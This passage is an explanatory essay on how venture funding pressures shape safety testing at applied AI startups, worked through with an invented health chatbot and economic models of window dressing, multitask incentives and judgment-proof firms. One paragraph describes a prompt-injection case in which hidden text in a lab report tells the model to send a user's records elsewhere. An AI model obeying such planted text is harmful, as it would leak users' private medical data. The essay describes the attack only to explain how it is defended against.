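# How early-stage funding pressures affect safety practice in AI startups

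## How are AI startups funded, and what does safety work involve for them?

An applied AI startup is a young company whose main product runs on another company's AI model. That model is a foundation model, a large model trained for general use that its maker rents out over the internet or offers for download. A few firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the strongest ones. Thousands of startups turn them into products, such as a tool that drafts contracts or an app that lets people chat about their symptoms.

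Most of these startups spend more than they earn for years, and venture capital covers the difference. Venture investors buy shares in many young companies, expect most of them to disappoint, and count on a few to repay the whole fund. They buy in rounds, usually a year or two apart, at prices that depend heavily on what the company has achieved since the last round. AI companies now raise most of the money. Among startups that use Carta's software to keep their shareholder records, AI companies raised more than 60% of the venture capital in the first quarter of 2026, according to Carta's *State of Private Markets* (2026). Makers of foundation models took nearly a quarter of that AI money, and applied companies took the rest.

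Tansy, an invented example, is a startup with five people and a chatbot that gives health advice to the public. It raised $3 million in a seed round, the first main sale of shares to outside investors. That gives it 18 months of runway, the time before its cash runs out.

### What Tansy buys and what it adds

Tansy rents its model from a supplier. Each time a user types a message, Tansy's software sends it to the supplier's computers through an API (application programming interface, which lets one program use another) and gets a reply. Tansy pays by the amount of text. The price includes some safety work, since the supplier has trained the model to decline certain requests and monitors it for abuse. Anthropic, for instance, has a Safeguards Team that runs detection and monitoring to enforce its *Usage Policy*.

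Tansy then adds its own components around the model. It writes instructions, placed before every conversation, on what role the model should play and when it should send someone to an emergency room. It supplies data, such as medical reference pages and the user's age and medicines. It may connect tools that let the model book an appointment or look up a drug interaction. It also designs the interface, including the sign-up page, the warnings, and the button for reaching a person.

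Many of the possible failures come from these additions, and the supplier can do little about them. It cannot know that a reference page in Tansy's library lists an out-of-date dose, or that the booking tool sometimes cancels the wrong appointment. Tansy cannot inspect the rented model's training data or retrain the model from scratch, and when the supplier retires a version, Tansy has to move to one that may answer differently.

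Other risks need work from both the supplier and Tansy. For example, the model might invent a dosage. The supplier can reduce how often the model makes things up, while Tansy can restrict answers to pages a clinician has checked, or block dosage questions altogether. A lab report might also contain hidden text that instructs the model to send the user's records elsewhere, an attack known as prompt injection. The supplier can train the model to ignore such text, while Tansy decides whether the model can send records anywhere. A startup that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines has more freedom to alter it, but no supplier monitors its traffic.

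Suppliers also set out in their terms who is responsible for what, and they assign much of the responsibility to the startup. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* prohibited "tailored advice that requires a license", including medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The policy covers products that other companies build on OpenAI's API as well as ChatGPT itself, according to *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a commentary by the law firm Baker Donelson. Anthropic requires human oversight and disclosure of AI involvement for high-risk consumer uses, but exempts dealings between businesses. An earlier Anthropic policy explicitly required a qualified professional to review content before consumers saw it and made the customer's business responsible for accuracy. Lawyers see such terms as self-protection, and Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms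 Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* described them as a way for model makers to shift liability.

The rule on professional review is awkward for Tansy, which has no doctor on staff, and it has been awkward for real developers too. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *API usage policy*, the maker of an app in which the model plays an "expert longevity doctor" wrote that the app was becoming popular and now had to make money, and that the rule was a worry. If a doctor had to read every message before it went out, replies would be too slow for a live chat. Tansy can realistically either keep to general information or pay a clinician to oversee the riskier conversations.

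### From demo day to Series A

Many founders begin at an accelerator, a programme of a few months that offers money, advice and introductions in return for shares. The best known is Y Combinator, whose terms are public. According to Nathoo's *The Y Combinator Deal*, it invests $500,000 in every company it accepts. It gets 7% of the company for $125,000. The other $375,000 turns into shares later, on the best terms the company gives any other early investor. If that investor's terms value the company at $15 million, Y Combinator gets another 2.5%. Y Combinator commits the money on the day it accepts the company, and the money does not depend on any milestone.

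The contract is a SAFE ("simple agreement for future equity"), which Carolynn Levy created at Y Combinator in 2013. An investor pays now and receives shares when the company next sells them at a fixed price. A SAFE is one short document, and the valuation cap is usually the only term to negotiate, according to Y Combinator's *The SAFE*.

Accelerators commonly end in a demo day, when founders present their companies to a room of investors. Other organisations also run demo days. *'Seattle's answer to YC Demo Day'* (Bishop, 2026) reports on one where 25 early-stage startups pitched to investors from Boston, New York, Colorado, the Bay Area and elsewhere. Founders want a growth figure to show by demo day. Y Combinator's president, Garry Tan, said in a Mixergy interview (*Garry Tan*) that revenue at companies in the programme used to grow 2–4% a week and now grows 10–20%. Over twelve weeks, the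 old rates multiply revenue by 1.3 to 1.6, and the new ones by 3 to 9. Later founders hear these figures, although Tan has an incentive to promote his own companies and revenue is easier to triple from $2,000 a month than from $200,000.

The seed round comes next. Peter Walker, who runs the data team at Carta, analyzed more than 1,000 rounds, across all stages, that software companies raised in the six months to July 2026. The median seed round was $4.1 million, for 18% of a company valued at $24.3 million (Walker, 2026, *Carta Data LinkedIn*). The median seed-stage company has four employees, according to Carta's *State of Startup Compensation H2 2025*. The average fell from 10.3 in 2021 to 6.2 in 2025, according to SaaStr, a publisher for software founders that drew on Carta's data. Tansy's headcount is therefore typical, and its funding is a little low.

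A company can raise a seed round with no revenue. *How Much Revenue Do You Need to Raise a Seed Round* (Walker, 2026) describes rounds closing at annual revenues of $0, $220,000 and $3.6 million.

At the Series A, the second main sale of shares, revenue matters much more. The median software round in Walker's July figures was $14.4 million, at a valuation of $80 million. (*H1 Mid-Year 2026 VC Market Insights* (2026), from the bookkeeping firm Pilot, gives $19.4 million, so the number depends on whose deals one counts.) The average team has grown to about 17. Investors mostly ask about annual recurring revenue, or ARR, which is subscription income scaled to a year. The venture firm CRV says a competitive round takes $2 million to $5 million of ARR for companies that sell software to businesses, and often less for consumer companies like Tansy. It gives median revenue at Series A as $2.5 million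 in 2025, about 75% more than in 2021. The first-half edition of Silicon Valley Bank's *State of the Markets* (2026) reports that the middle half of companies raising a Series A have revenue between $1 million and $6.5 million, and that some have none.

Walker (2026), in *Seed Rounds Close at Zero ARR and at 3.6 Million ARR*, used the bank's data to calculate that median revenue at Series A is 11.3 times median revenue at seed. Growing that much in 18 months requires revenue to rise by about 14% every month. The 11.3 multiple should be read with caution because it compares two different groups of companies, and the second leaves out startups that never reached a Series A. But investors will measure Tansy against the companies that did, and even those sometimes fall short of what investors want. In June 2026 Walker discussed a since-deleted post by an investor who had turned down a founder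 on course to go from $1.5 million to $5 million of ARR in a year. Walker thought the refusal defensible because a fund is looking for the rare company that can repay the entire fund, and this investor may already have met several with the same growth curve.

Expectations have risen partly because some companies are growing faster. Companies founded in 2022 reached median revenue of $5.6 million after four years, up from the usual $2 million to $3 million, according to the second-half edition of SVB's *State of the Markets* (2026). Investors' priorities in Europe have shifted in the same direction. In a European Investment Fund survey of 538 fund managers (EIF, 2026), the criteria for AI companies that had gained the most weight over two years were revenue, the ability to scale, proprietary data, customer retention and profitability, while the weight given to model performance had changed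 comparatively little.

Startups are usually advised to raise money every 18 to 24 months. Walker's *Time Between Startup Rounds Is Finally Trending Down* puts the median gap between seed and Series A at 1.9 years, or almost 23 months, at the end of 2025. Tansy has enough money for 18 months. To cover the difference, it will have to earn money, spend less, or ask its existing investors for a top-up, known as an extension or bridge round. Short runways are common. Pilot estimates that 47% of venture-backed technology startups have less than a year of runway, up from 41% in June 2024.

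AI companies raise larger seed and Series A rounds than the broader market (Fenwick, *Venture Beacon*, 2026), but funding is concentrated, and some founders may still struggle to raise money. In 2025, the top tenth of the US startups that raised money through Carta took about half of it, while the bottom half took 14% (Dowd, *At early stages of VC, rising round sizes and record-breaking valuations*, 2026). Seed funding then fell by nearly half in the first six months of 2026, to $3.8 billion by an early count, even as late-stage companies raised more (Neville, *The venture market shifted in the first half of the year*, 2026).

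### What safety work consists of

Tansy could fail people in several ways that need different remedies. It could harm a user even when the software is running normally and nobody has broken in, for example by recommending rest to someone who describes chest pain. It could also suffer a security failure, in which an outsider or a bug exposes or alters something it should not, such as a stranger's chat history. Encrypting the chat histories would not make the medical advice safer. Or the company could make a false claim, such as advertising the chatbot as "clinically validated" when no one has run a trial. False claims about AI are common, if SVB is right that two in five "AI" companies exaggerate their technology. These failures can overlap, since a user who believes the advertisement is more likely to act on the bad advice.

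Safety testing is the work a team does before release to find out how often and how badly the product can hurt someone. At Tansy, the team might start by listing the situations that worry it: vaguely worded emergencies, pregnancy, children, eating disorders, and people who may hurt themselves. It would write perhaps 300 test messages for these situations, and a clinician would set down what an acceptable answer must contain. An engineer would run each message several times, because the model's answers vary, and compare the number of failures with a limit the team had set beforehand. People would then deliberately try to get unsafe answers from the chatbot, by pressing it over a long conversation or by posing as a nurse. The team should first ask its supplier whether this is allowed. The activities OpenAI prohibited in October 2025 included "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our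 safeguards", and a startup would want to know whether that covers tests of its own product. The team would repeat the tests whenever it changed the instructions, the data or the model.

A test run with no failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If *n* independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence. For 300 tests, that is 1%. If 2,000 users a month bring Tansy the kind of problem it tested for, a perfect score on those 300 tests is compatible with 20 bad answers a month. This assumes that real users write the way the testers did.

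Someone therefore has to keep checking the chatbot's answers after release, which is called monitoring. Tansy would store conversations, with users' consent and some care for privacy, and run a program to flag worrying ones. Every week, a person would read the flagged conversations and a random sample of the others. Users would have an easy way to complain, and an alarm would go off if the rate of bad answers jumped. Startups commonly have dashboards already, but these tend to track whether the servers are up and whether customers come back, so they can miss dangerous advice. The supplier's monitoring can miss it too, because it looks for breaches of the supplier's rules and cannot establish whether an answer about insulin was right for a given user.

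Incident handling starts when monitoring or a user complaint reveals a problem. Suppose a user writes one night that the chatbot told her to double her blood-pressure tablets. Someone needs the authority to switch off dosage answers that night. The team then searches its records for other people who got similar advice and warns them, traces the cause (say, a mistyped reference page), fixes it, and adds the case to its test messages so that it will notice if the fault returns. Most of this must be prepared in advance. If Tansy kept no conversations, it cannot find the other users, and if it never built a switch for dosage answers, it can stop the advice only by taking the whole product down.

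### What two months of it would cost

The sums below for Tansy's budget leave out any income from customers. They assume that spending is steady and that each person costs $20,000 a month, including taxes, benefits and equipment. That figure is a guess, and it may be low for a sought-after AI engineer, since median pay for such engineers at startups rose 9.1% between January 2024 and February 2026, according to Carta.

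| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Seed round | $3,000,000 |
| Spending per month over 18 months | $166,667 |
| – pay for five people | $100,000 |
| – model fees, computing, lawyers, marketing, everything else | $66,667 |
| One engineer on safety work for two months | $40,000 |
| – as a share of the round | 1.3% |
| – as runway | about 7 days |

Two months should be enough to write a first set of tests, set up the storing and flagging of conversations, and add an off switch. A clinician's help might add $6,000 (40 hours at $150 an hour), and reading conversations for half a day a week afterwards would cost about $2,000 a month. These costs look manageable. Tansy's runway ends nearly five months before the median date of a Series A, and covering that gap at its present rate of spending would cost $800,000, twenty times as much as the engineer.

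Tansy pays the engineer the same salary whatever they work on, however, so the real loss is the time taken from other work. If three of the company's five people write code, it has 54 engineer-months before its cash runs out, and safety takes two of them, just under 4%. That is tolerable if the other two engineers can carry on working and the product comes out on time.

If the release has to wait two months for the tests, Tansy spends $333,333, or 11% of the round, during the delay. If its revenue would have grown by 14% a month, starting two months late also leaves that revenue about 24% lower whenever it goes to investors. For example, it would have $1.9 million in annual recurring revenue instead of $2.5 million.

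## Why might the need to raise money reduce safety work?

Economists have described four ways in which seeking the next funding round could lead a founder to skip safety work, even when it seems affordable. For Tansy, the work would take two months of an engineer's time and cost 1.3% of its seed round. The original papers are not about AI products, and most are not about safety, so applying them to a health chatbot requires some extra assumptions.

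### Looking good for the next investor

Economists call funding in rounds staged finance. One drawback, which Cornelli and Yosha (2003) pointed out in *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities*, is that if the investor can walk away between rounds, the entrepreneur gains by making short-term results look better than the project deserves. They call this "window dressing". In their 1997 working paper, *Stage financing and the role of convertible debt*, the entrepreneur always does this when the investor holds a plain mixture of debt and equity.

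They also propose a solution, which is to give the investor a loan that can be swapped for shares. The better the company looks, the more likely the investor is to swap and take a large part of the company from the founder. With the right terms, the founder no longer benefits from window dressing. A SAFE does not have this effect because its holders cannot choose whether to convert, and making the company look better either reduces the fraction they receive or leaves it unchanged.

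The cure also depends on what one assumes about founders. Laux (2026), in *Financing Constraints, Performance Manipulation, and Founder Replacement*, notes that Cornelli and Yosha left out two things: the founder's choice of how hard to work, and the value a founder places on staying in charge. Once Laux adds them, some window dressing survives even the best possible contract. In this model investors see an early signal and replace the founder if it is bad. A capable founder always produces a good signal. One who turns out to be unsuited to the job produces it with probability *m*, which depends on how much effort the founder puts into faking:

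*m* = (1 − *a*)(*B* − *Y*)/*k*

Here *a* is the chance that the founder is capable, *B* is what staying in charge is worth to the founder, *Y* is the payment for leaving, and *k* measures how hard the signal is to fake. If *Y* equals *B*, the founder has no reason to fake the signal. But a company that needs a lot of outside money cannot afford to promise that much, because its investors would no longer break even.

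In Laux's example, *a* = 0.6, *B* = 2 and *k* = 1.6. A venture that needs 4.32 units of capital or less can promise the full payment, and nobody fakes anything. One that needs 4.78 can promise only 1.39, and 15% of unsuited founders then pass for capable ones (*m* = 0.15). The result also applies to the decision that matters for Tansy, whether to put in more money, where a larger follow-on investment makes the manipulation worse.

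Laux's founders engage in window dressing by offering steep discounts to bring sales forward, running promotions that inflate user numbers, or choosing a flattering definition of a metric. None of this hurts users, and Laux's account doesn't mention safety. The link to safety is an inference. Window dressing takes time, which a five-person company has to take from other work. Tansy's engineers could spend the month before an investor meeting perfecting ten chosen conversations or testing how the chatbot handles 300 unpleasant ones. The testing might also produce a failure rate that the founders would rather not have in writing.

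A founder can also mislead investors without faking anything, by choosing which experiment to run. Chicago Booth's *Insider Information Can Mislead Start-Up Investors* describes research by Azarmsa and Cong, who cite the drone company Skycatch. Skycatch pursued one big contract with a well-known company, which was more likely to impress its backers, when the same resources could have paid for several smaller trials with a better chance of success. Small trials are also a good way to find faults while few people are exposed to them, so this kind of choice seems more worrying for safety than inflated sales figures.

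*Entrepreneurial manipulation with staged financing* (Yung, 2019) finds that staging can either increase or reduce manipulation compared with paying everything up front, and that founders who manipulate early tend to keep doing it. Laux's results suggest that needing relatively little capital should reduce window dressing at applied AI startups, which rent their models. But Laux also names AI as a field in which even specialist investors struggle to judge performance, which should increase window dressing.

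If startups neglect safety work to make themselves look better to investors, they should neglect it most in the months before a funding round and less once the money arrives. The effect should also be weaker when founders are rich or have arranged something to fall back on if the company fails. A company that tests just as little in the month after closing a round as in the month before must have some other reason.

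### Work that investors can count

Critics of paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores say that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and clear writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, turned this complaint into a general theory.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker has two tasks, and how burdensome the work is depends only on the total effort. The worker therefore shifts effort to whichever task pays more for additional effort, and does both only if that pay is equal. The employer cannot reward a task it cannot measure, so any bonus on the other task draws all the effort to that one. If the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus, assuming people will do a reasonable amount of work without one and divide it as the employer asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom use the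 theory to explain why people who remodel their homes rarely offer the builder a bonus for finishing on time. The bonus would make the builder hurry, and nobody can write "attention to detail" into a contract in a way a court could measure.

For Tansy, the measured task is growth. Investors can compare its annual recurring revenue with that of a hundred other companies in an afternoon. Safety is much harder to compare, since a system that passes all 300 tests could still fail about 1% of the time. No single investor can switch the founders to the fixed wage, because their "bonus" is the price of the next round, which other people will often set.

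The theory does not always hold, because effort on one task may make the other easier, and rewarding the measured task then helps both. Engineers could also use Tansy's test messages to check whether last night's change broke the product, which may help them ship faster. Growth pressure could then lead to more testing of that kind, though probably not to more weekly reading of conversations, which does not speed up development.

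Ownership also affects a founder's incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom compare fast-food franchisees, who keep at least 90% of their sales, with managers of company-owned branches, who typically get no explicit bonus on sales or profit. The franchisees' strong incentive is workable because they own part of the business's long-term value and so have a reason to look after it. A large shareholding similarly gives a founder a reason to protect the company's reputation, but it gives no such reason to prevent harm that is never traced back to the company.

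Their last remedy is to give the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another. A company of 17 can assign someone to safety and judge them by different standards from the sales team. A company of five, where three people write all the code, will find this difficult.

The theory predicts that startups will do less unmeasured safety work as the rewards for growth increase, and that the drop will be largest in teams too small to assign safety and growth to different people. It also predicts that startups will put more effort into safety work that is measured. If hospitals started asking for a pass rate on a safety test, startups would work to raise it, and some would do so by gaming the test. In 1989, a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. It would count against the theory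 if companies under strong growth pressure did as much unmeasured safety work as similar companies under little pressure.

### A fund that lives on its best investment

In 1999 the venture firms Sequoia Capital and Kleiner Perkins each invested $12.5 million in Google. Sequoia's stake was worth over $4 billion when it sold in 2005, or 320 times what it cost, according to *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* by Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf. Few investments do that well, but venture returns are always lopsided. About 55% of the startups that received venture capital between 1985 and 2009 ended at a loss, while around 6% returned more than five times the money invested and produced over half of the gross return. (These figures are from the paper, as reported in a Thought Economics article of the same name.) Statisticians call a distribution with such a long tail a power law.

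Tansy, a hypothetical startup, has a careful plan and a fast one. The careful plan gives an even chance of a company worth $50 million and otherwise nothing, so its expected value is $25 million. The fast plan gives a 4% chance of a company worth $1 billion and otherwise nothing, so its expected value is $40 million. A founder whose entire wealth is in Tansy might sensibly choose the careful plan. An investor with 30 such companies would prefer that they all choose the fast one. If the companies succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.96^30, or about 71%.

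*Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) describes an implicit bargain between investors and founders. Founders agree to take large risks, and in return investors let them sell some shares early if the company grows, keep them in their jobs if it struggles, and soften the consequences for them if it fails. Investors known as founder-friendly win better deals but monitor founders less closely. Users and others outside the bargain bear risks without compensation.

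This complicates Laux's theory, in which a soft landing is good because a founder who has one doesn't need to exaggerate the company's results. In Broughman and Wansley's theory, a soft landing is part of what founders get in return for taking big risks. Both theories could be right, in which case a generous exit package might lead founders to report honestly on a reckless plan.

Contract terms can make founders more willing to take risks. Investors usually hold a liquidation preference, the right to get a set amount back before the founders receive anything. If that amount is $20 million and the founders keep the rest, selling the company for a guaranteed $25 million leaves them $5 million. An even chance of $50 million or nothing has the same expected value for the company, but is worth $15 million on average to the founders. *Venture Fraud* (Dyck, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares the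 preference to the strike price of an option and argues that a higher one encourages founders to gamble.

The power law gives investors a reason to resist delay and any precaution that makes the product less popular, such as blocking all dosage questions, but not to resist safety work in general. A diversified investor accepts variance to get a high expected return, and variance alone is worth nothing. Skipping a $40,000 test that causes no delay does not make Tansy any more likely to become the next Google. We would therefore expect venture-backed companies to test in parallel with the launch and to postpone a launch less often than similar companies that live on their own revenue. If they postpone just as often, lopsided returns are not doing much harm to safety.

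### Too little to lose

Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm can pay only $30,000, and so has no financial reason to treat the accident as worse than a $30,000 one. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models this. An injurer can spend *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. The socially optimal spending minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, but an injurer who is indifferent to risk and has assets of *y*, less than *h*, minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*. The smaller the assets, the less the injurer spends on care, and below some level of assets it spends nothing. The model assumes that the harm has a fixed size and that a liable injurer pays as much as it can.

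Suppose Tansy considers a fuller programme of tests than its engineer could manage alone, with outside testers and a panel of clinicians. The programme costs $200,000 and cuts the yearly chance of a $50 million harm, such as a run of wrong dosage answers that injures several dozen people, from 2% to 0.5%. Over a year, the expected saving to society is 1.5% of $50 million, or $750,000, which is well above the cost of the tests. But Tansy has $3 million and cannot lose more than that in court, so its own expected saving is 1.5% of $3 million, or $45,000. By this calculation, the company is $155,000 better off without the tests. It would need assets of about $13.3 million to break even on them.

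Tansy's assets also shrink as it spends money. With one month of runway left, it has around $167,000, and the same tests would save it $2,500. The threat of a lawsuit therefore weakens as the founders' need for a new round grows.

Even under these pressures, cheap precautions can be worth buying. If the engineer's two months cost $40,000 and reduced the risk by the same amount, Tansy would come out $5,000 ahead. This fits Shavell's model, in which companies usually take gradually less care as their assets shrink. On that model, a startup with little to lose would buy the cheapest precautions but stop too early.

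How much Tansy gains from testing depends on the legal rule. The example so far has assumed strict liability, under which Tansy pays whenever it causes harm. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so a company that runs the tests escapes liability entirely. Testing then saves Tansy the full 2% of $3 million, or $60,000, and the assets needed to make testing worthwhile fall to $10 million. Shavell proves that negligence weakens the judgment-proof problem without eliminating it. The proof assumes that care takes effort rather than money, and *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) treats the comparison between the two rules as dependent on that assumption. The assumption makes little difference for Tansy, because spending $200,000 on tests only reduces the money left for victims from $3 million to $2.8 million.

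Fundraising can add to the cost of testing. If the tests delay the release, and the delay cuts the chance of raising a round by one percentage point, then for a round worth $40 million to the owners, they lose an expected $400,000. That is nearly nine times what the tests save them in court.

The table also includes a higher estimate of what the owners could lose, because a disaster might destroy the whole company and not only use up its cash. The median seed-stage software company in Carta's figures is valued at $24.3 million.

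| Whose costs and benefits | Expected saving from tests | Cost of tests and delay | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society, no delay | $750,000 | $200,000 | +$550,000 |
| Company with $3 million to lose, no delay | $45,000 | $200,000 | −$155,000 |
| Company with $3 million to lose, delay | $45,000 | $600,000 | −$555,000 |
| Owners with $24.3 million to lose, no delay | $364,500 | $200,000 | +$164,500 |
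| Owners with $24.3 million to lose, delay | $364,500 | $600,000 | −$235,500 |
| Society, delay, owners' loss counted in full | $750,000 | $600,000 | +$150,000 |

If the harm would wipe out a company that is really worth $24.3 million, its owners should pay for the tests without prompting, as long as testing causes no delay. This is a serious objection to the simple version of the judgment-proof argument. But seed valuations are somewhat optimistic. At half that valuation, the saving drops to about $182,000 and the owners would again decline to pay for the tests. With the delay, they would decline even at the full valuation.

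The bottom row is deliberately unfavorable to the tests because it counts the owners' lost chance of a round as a loss to society, although some of that money would presumably go to another startup. The tests are still worth running, but only just. If the delay reduced the owners' chance of raising a round by 1.4 percentage points instead of one, releasing on time would be better for society too, so delaying until the product is safe is not always the right choice.

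Fundraising could also encourage testing. In the same example, if evidence of testing increased the chance of raising the round by 0.4 percentage points, that would be worth $160,000, and even the company with $3 million to lose would pay for the tests. Investors who asked for the tests could easily have more influence than the courts on whether startups run them.

An insurance policy covering the full $50 million, at a fair price, would cost Tansy $1 million a year if it had not run the tests, and 94% of the premium would pay for losses it would never otherwise bear. Few founders would buy that voluntarily. If the law required it and the insurer could check whether Tansy had run the tests, running them would cut the premium by $750,000, so Tansy would run them. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that cover makes a company less careful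 when insurers cannot see how careful it is, and that such requirements may shut out some parties with few assets.

The judgment-proof argument predicts that companies with more to lose do more safety work, and that safety work falls furthest short where one failure could do far more damage than the company could pay for. A startup whose product gives medical advice should therefore fall further short than one whose product writes slogans. If startups with ample capital are no more careful than poor ones with similar products, the argument is much weaker.

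### Reasons to test anyway

Founders may have little reason to fear that a safety scandal would end their careers. The best recent evidence comes from fraud. Dyck and colleagues collected 614 cases of alleged fraud at American venture-backed startups, matched the founders involved with others who had similar characteristics, such as experience and education, and counted the new venture-backed companies that each group went on to start. They found no difference. The sample includes lawsuits that courts dismissed, so some of the accused may have been innocent, which would make investors look more forgiving than they are. Older studies that Dyck and colleagues cite did find that reputation restrained venture investors and that markets punished those linked to fraud, but their data end in 2005 and 2007. Still, investors who will back a founder accused of misleading investors seem unlikely to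 reject one for misleading a patient. Customers may be less forgiving, and a startup that sells to hospitals has more reason to worry than one that sells to anonymous app users.

Investors do not want their companies to collapse either, but an early investor can lose more from a delay that makes a huge success less likely. For the fund that put $3 million into Tansy, cutting the risk of a wipeout by 1.5 percentage points is worth $45,000, counting only the money it invested. A delay that reduced the chance of a Google-sized $4 billion stake by one in 10,000 would cost it $400,000 on average. *Due Diligence Dilemma* (Aran and Packin, 2025) similarly argues that skipping checks before an investment can be rational for a fund that spreads its bets, while employees and customers have no portfolio to protect them. Once a company has succeeded and the fund's stake is worth $100 million, the same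 reduction in risk is worth $1.5 million, and the fund should be pleased to see the company spend $200,000 on it. Investors' self-interest therefore protects the users of established, successful companies better than the users of seed-stage products.

That may be tolerable if seed-stage products cannot do much harm, and often they can't. Suppose Tansy has so few users that its worst plausible failure would cost only $3 million. Then the $200,000 programme saves society $45,000, the same amount it saves the company, so it isn't worth buying. The judgment-proof problem also disappears, since Tansy could pay for the damage. On this view, founders are right to put off expensive testing, and an investor or regulator who forced it on them would be wasting money.

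This seems correct for many products, but only for a limited time. The programme becomes worthwhile for society when the possible harm reaches $13.3 million. If harm grows in line with revenue, Tansy reaches that point in about 11 months at the 14% monthly growth that a typical path to Series A requires. At the 20% weekly growth that Garry Tan reports for the faster Y Combinator companies, it takes about eight weeks, which is less time than Tansy would need to build the tests and act on the results. Harm also does not always depend on the number of users. A chatbot with 50 users can contribute to a death, and one with access to a hospital's booking system can do damage well beyond its own customers.

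The best counterargument is that money also pays for safety staff. The $200,000 programme takes 6.7% of Tansy's seed round but only 1.4% of the median Series A of $14.4 million. After raising that much, the company has more to lose and the tests save it $216,000, so it would buy them even if its owners cared only about lawsuits. It can also afford someone who works only on safety, as Holmstrom and Milgrom would recommend. Laux's founders also manipulate less when they need less outside money.

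Having money and needing to raise it can therefore have opposite effects. Window dressing should ease in the weeks after a Series A, then return as the next round approaches. Fear of lawsuits should be strongest right after the round and fade as the cash runs down. The incentive to favor growth because it is measured should stay about the same unless somebody starts measuring safety. Pressure from a fund that needs one big winner might even increase, because investors who have just paid $14.4 million at an $80 million valuation need the company to become much larger to earn the return they want. A study that only compared well-funded startups with poorly funded ones would mix these effects together. One that tracked the same company's testing month by month, against its remaining runway, would have a better chance of telling them apart.

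## What does raising money on demos do to testing?

Before a funding round, much of a founder's effort to make the company look good goes into the demo, a short presentation of the product at work. The founder may run it live in a meeting or send investors a recording. A demo shows that the product can do something at least once, but it gives very little evidence of how often the product will fail, which users also need to know.

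### Why one clean run proves so little

Suppose Tansy adds a feature that books a specialist for the user. The software has to complete ten steps, including reading the request, checking the insurance, finding clinics and comparing times, and it gets each step right 95% of the time. If errors at different steps are independent and the software cannot recover from any of them, it completes the whole task 0.95^10 of the time, or about 60%. If the founders film five attempts, the chance that all five fail is 0.40^5, or about 1%, so they have about a 99% chance of getting at least one clean recording.

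A much worse product could still produce a clean demo with more takes. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the whole task succeeds only 11% of the time, but 20 takes still give a 90% chance of at least one clean take.

An investor should therefore learn almost nothing from the recording. If an investor thinks the feature is equally likely to work 60% of the time or 99% of the time, watching the best of five takes should raise the probability of the better product from 50% to only 50.3%. One successful live run would instead raise it to 62%, and ten in a row to 99%. Live demos can thus expose a product that barely works. But ten clean runs hardly help distinguish a product that works 99% of the time from one that works 99.9% of the time (the probability of the better product rises from 50% to 52%), and that difference matters a great deal for a health product.

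If a product fails at rate *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the highest failure rate consistent with the clean runs at 95% confidence. The 3/*n* shortcut approximates this but is slightly too high when *n* is small.

| Clean runs in a row | Highest failure rate still compatible | Failures a day at 10,000 sessions |
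|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The table assumes that someone counted every run. If the founders threw away the bad takes, even the first row is too generous.

Researchers who study AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps by using other software, treat consistency as separate from ability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines "outcome consistency" as whether an agent consistently succeeds or fails when it repeats the same task. According to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), a model might solve a hard mathematics problem once and then fail it five times after a slight change to its randomness setting. Better models make each step more reliable, but companies then give them longer tasks. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, a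 ten-step task succeeds about 99% of the time and a hundred-step task about 90%.

### What a test for rare harms needs

Suppose one in 200 of Tansy's conversations involves a medical emergency, and the chatbot mishandles 2% of those. That is one dangerous answer in every 10,000 conversations. A test of 300 ordinary conversations would have about a 3% chance of finding even one dangerous answer. To show that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000, Tansy would need 30,000 conversations with no dangerous answers. Having a clinician review them at two minutes each and $150 an hour would cost $150,000.

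Testing only emergencies is far cheaper. If the chatbot answers about 150 emergency messages without a mistake, this shows that the chatbot mishandles no more than 2% of such messages. Checking the answers takes the clinician five hours and costs $750. Demos leave these messages out because founders understandably don't want to show investors a user with chest pain.

To get this saving, Tansy has to know that emergencies make up one conversation in 200 and what they look like, and before launch it can only guess. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* lists test sets that do not reflect real user failures among the common causes of misleading scores, and points to the support queue and the bug tracker as sources of such failures. It also lists ambiguous tasks, which can make a good product look bad.

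The messages also need variety. Running 30 messages ten times each gives 300 results, but they mostly show how the chatbot handles those 30 messages.

With one failure in 300 test messages instead of none, the highest failure rate compatible with the results rises from 1% to about 1.6%. If the engineers fix the fault and run the same 300 messages again, a perfect score is weaker evidence than it would have been the first time, because they adjusted the product to pass those messages. They need to test it on new ones. When a demo fails, though, the team can repeat the same task, because the new take is meant to replace the failed one.

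### What founders told Winecoff and Watkins

This would matter little if founders polished the demo for investors but still tested properly in private. The best evidence on whether they do is an interview study by Winecoff and Watkins (2022), *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*. They interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 American startups that had raised less than $50 million or had not gone beyond a Series B, the third main sale of shares. Seven of the entrepreneurs worked in healthcare, six in business analytics, five in fitness and wellness, and the rest in other fields, such as aviation and agriculture. Winecoff and Watkins recruited them through mailing lists, cold messages and personal contacts.

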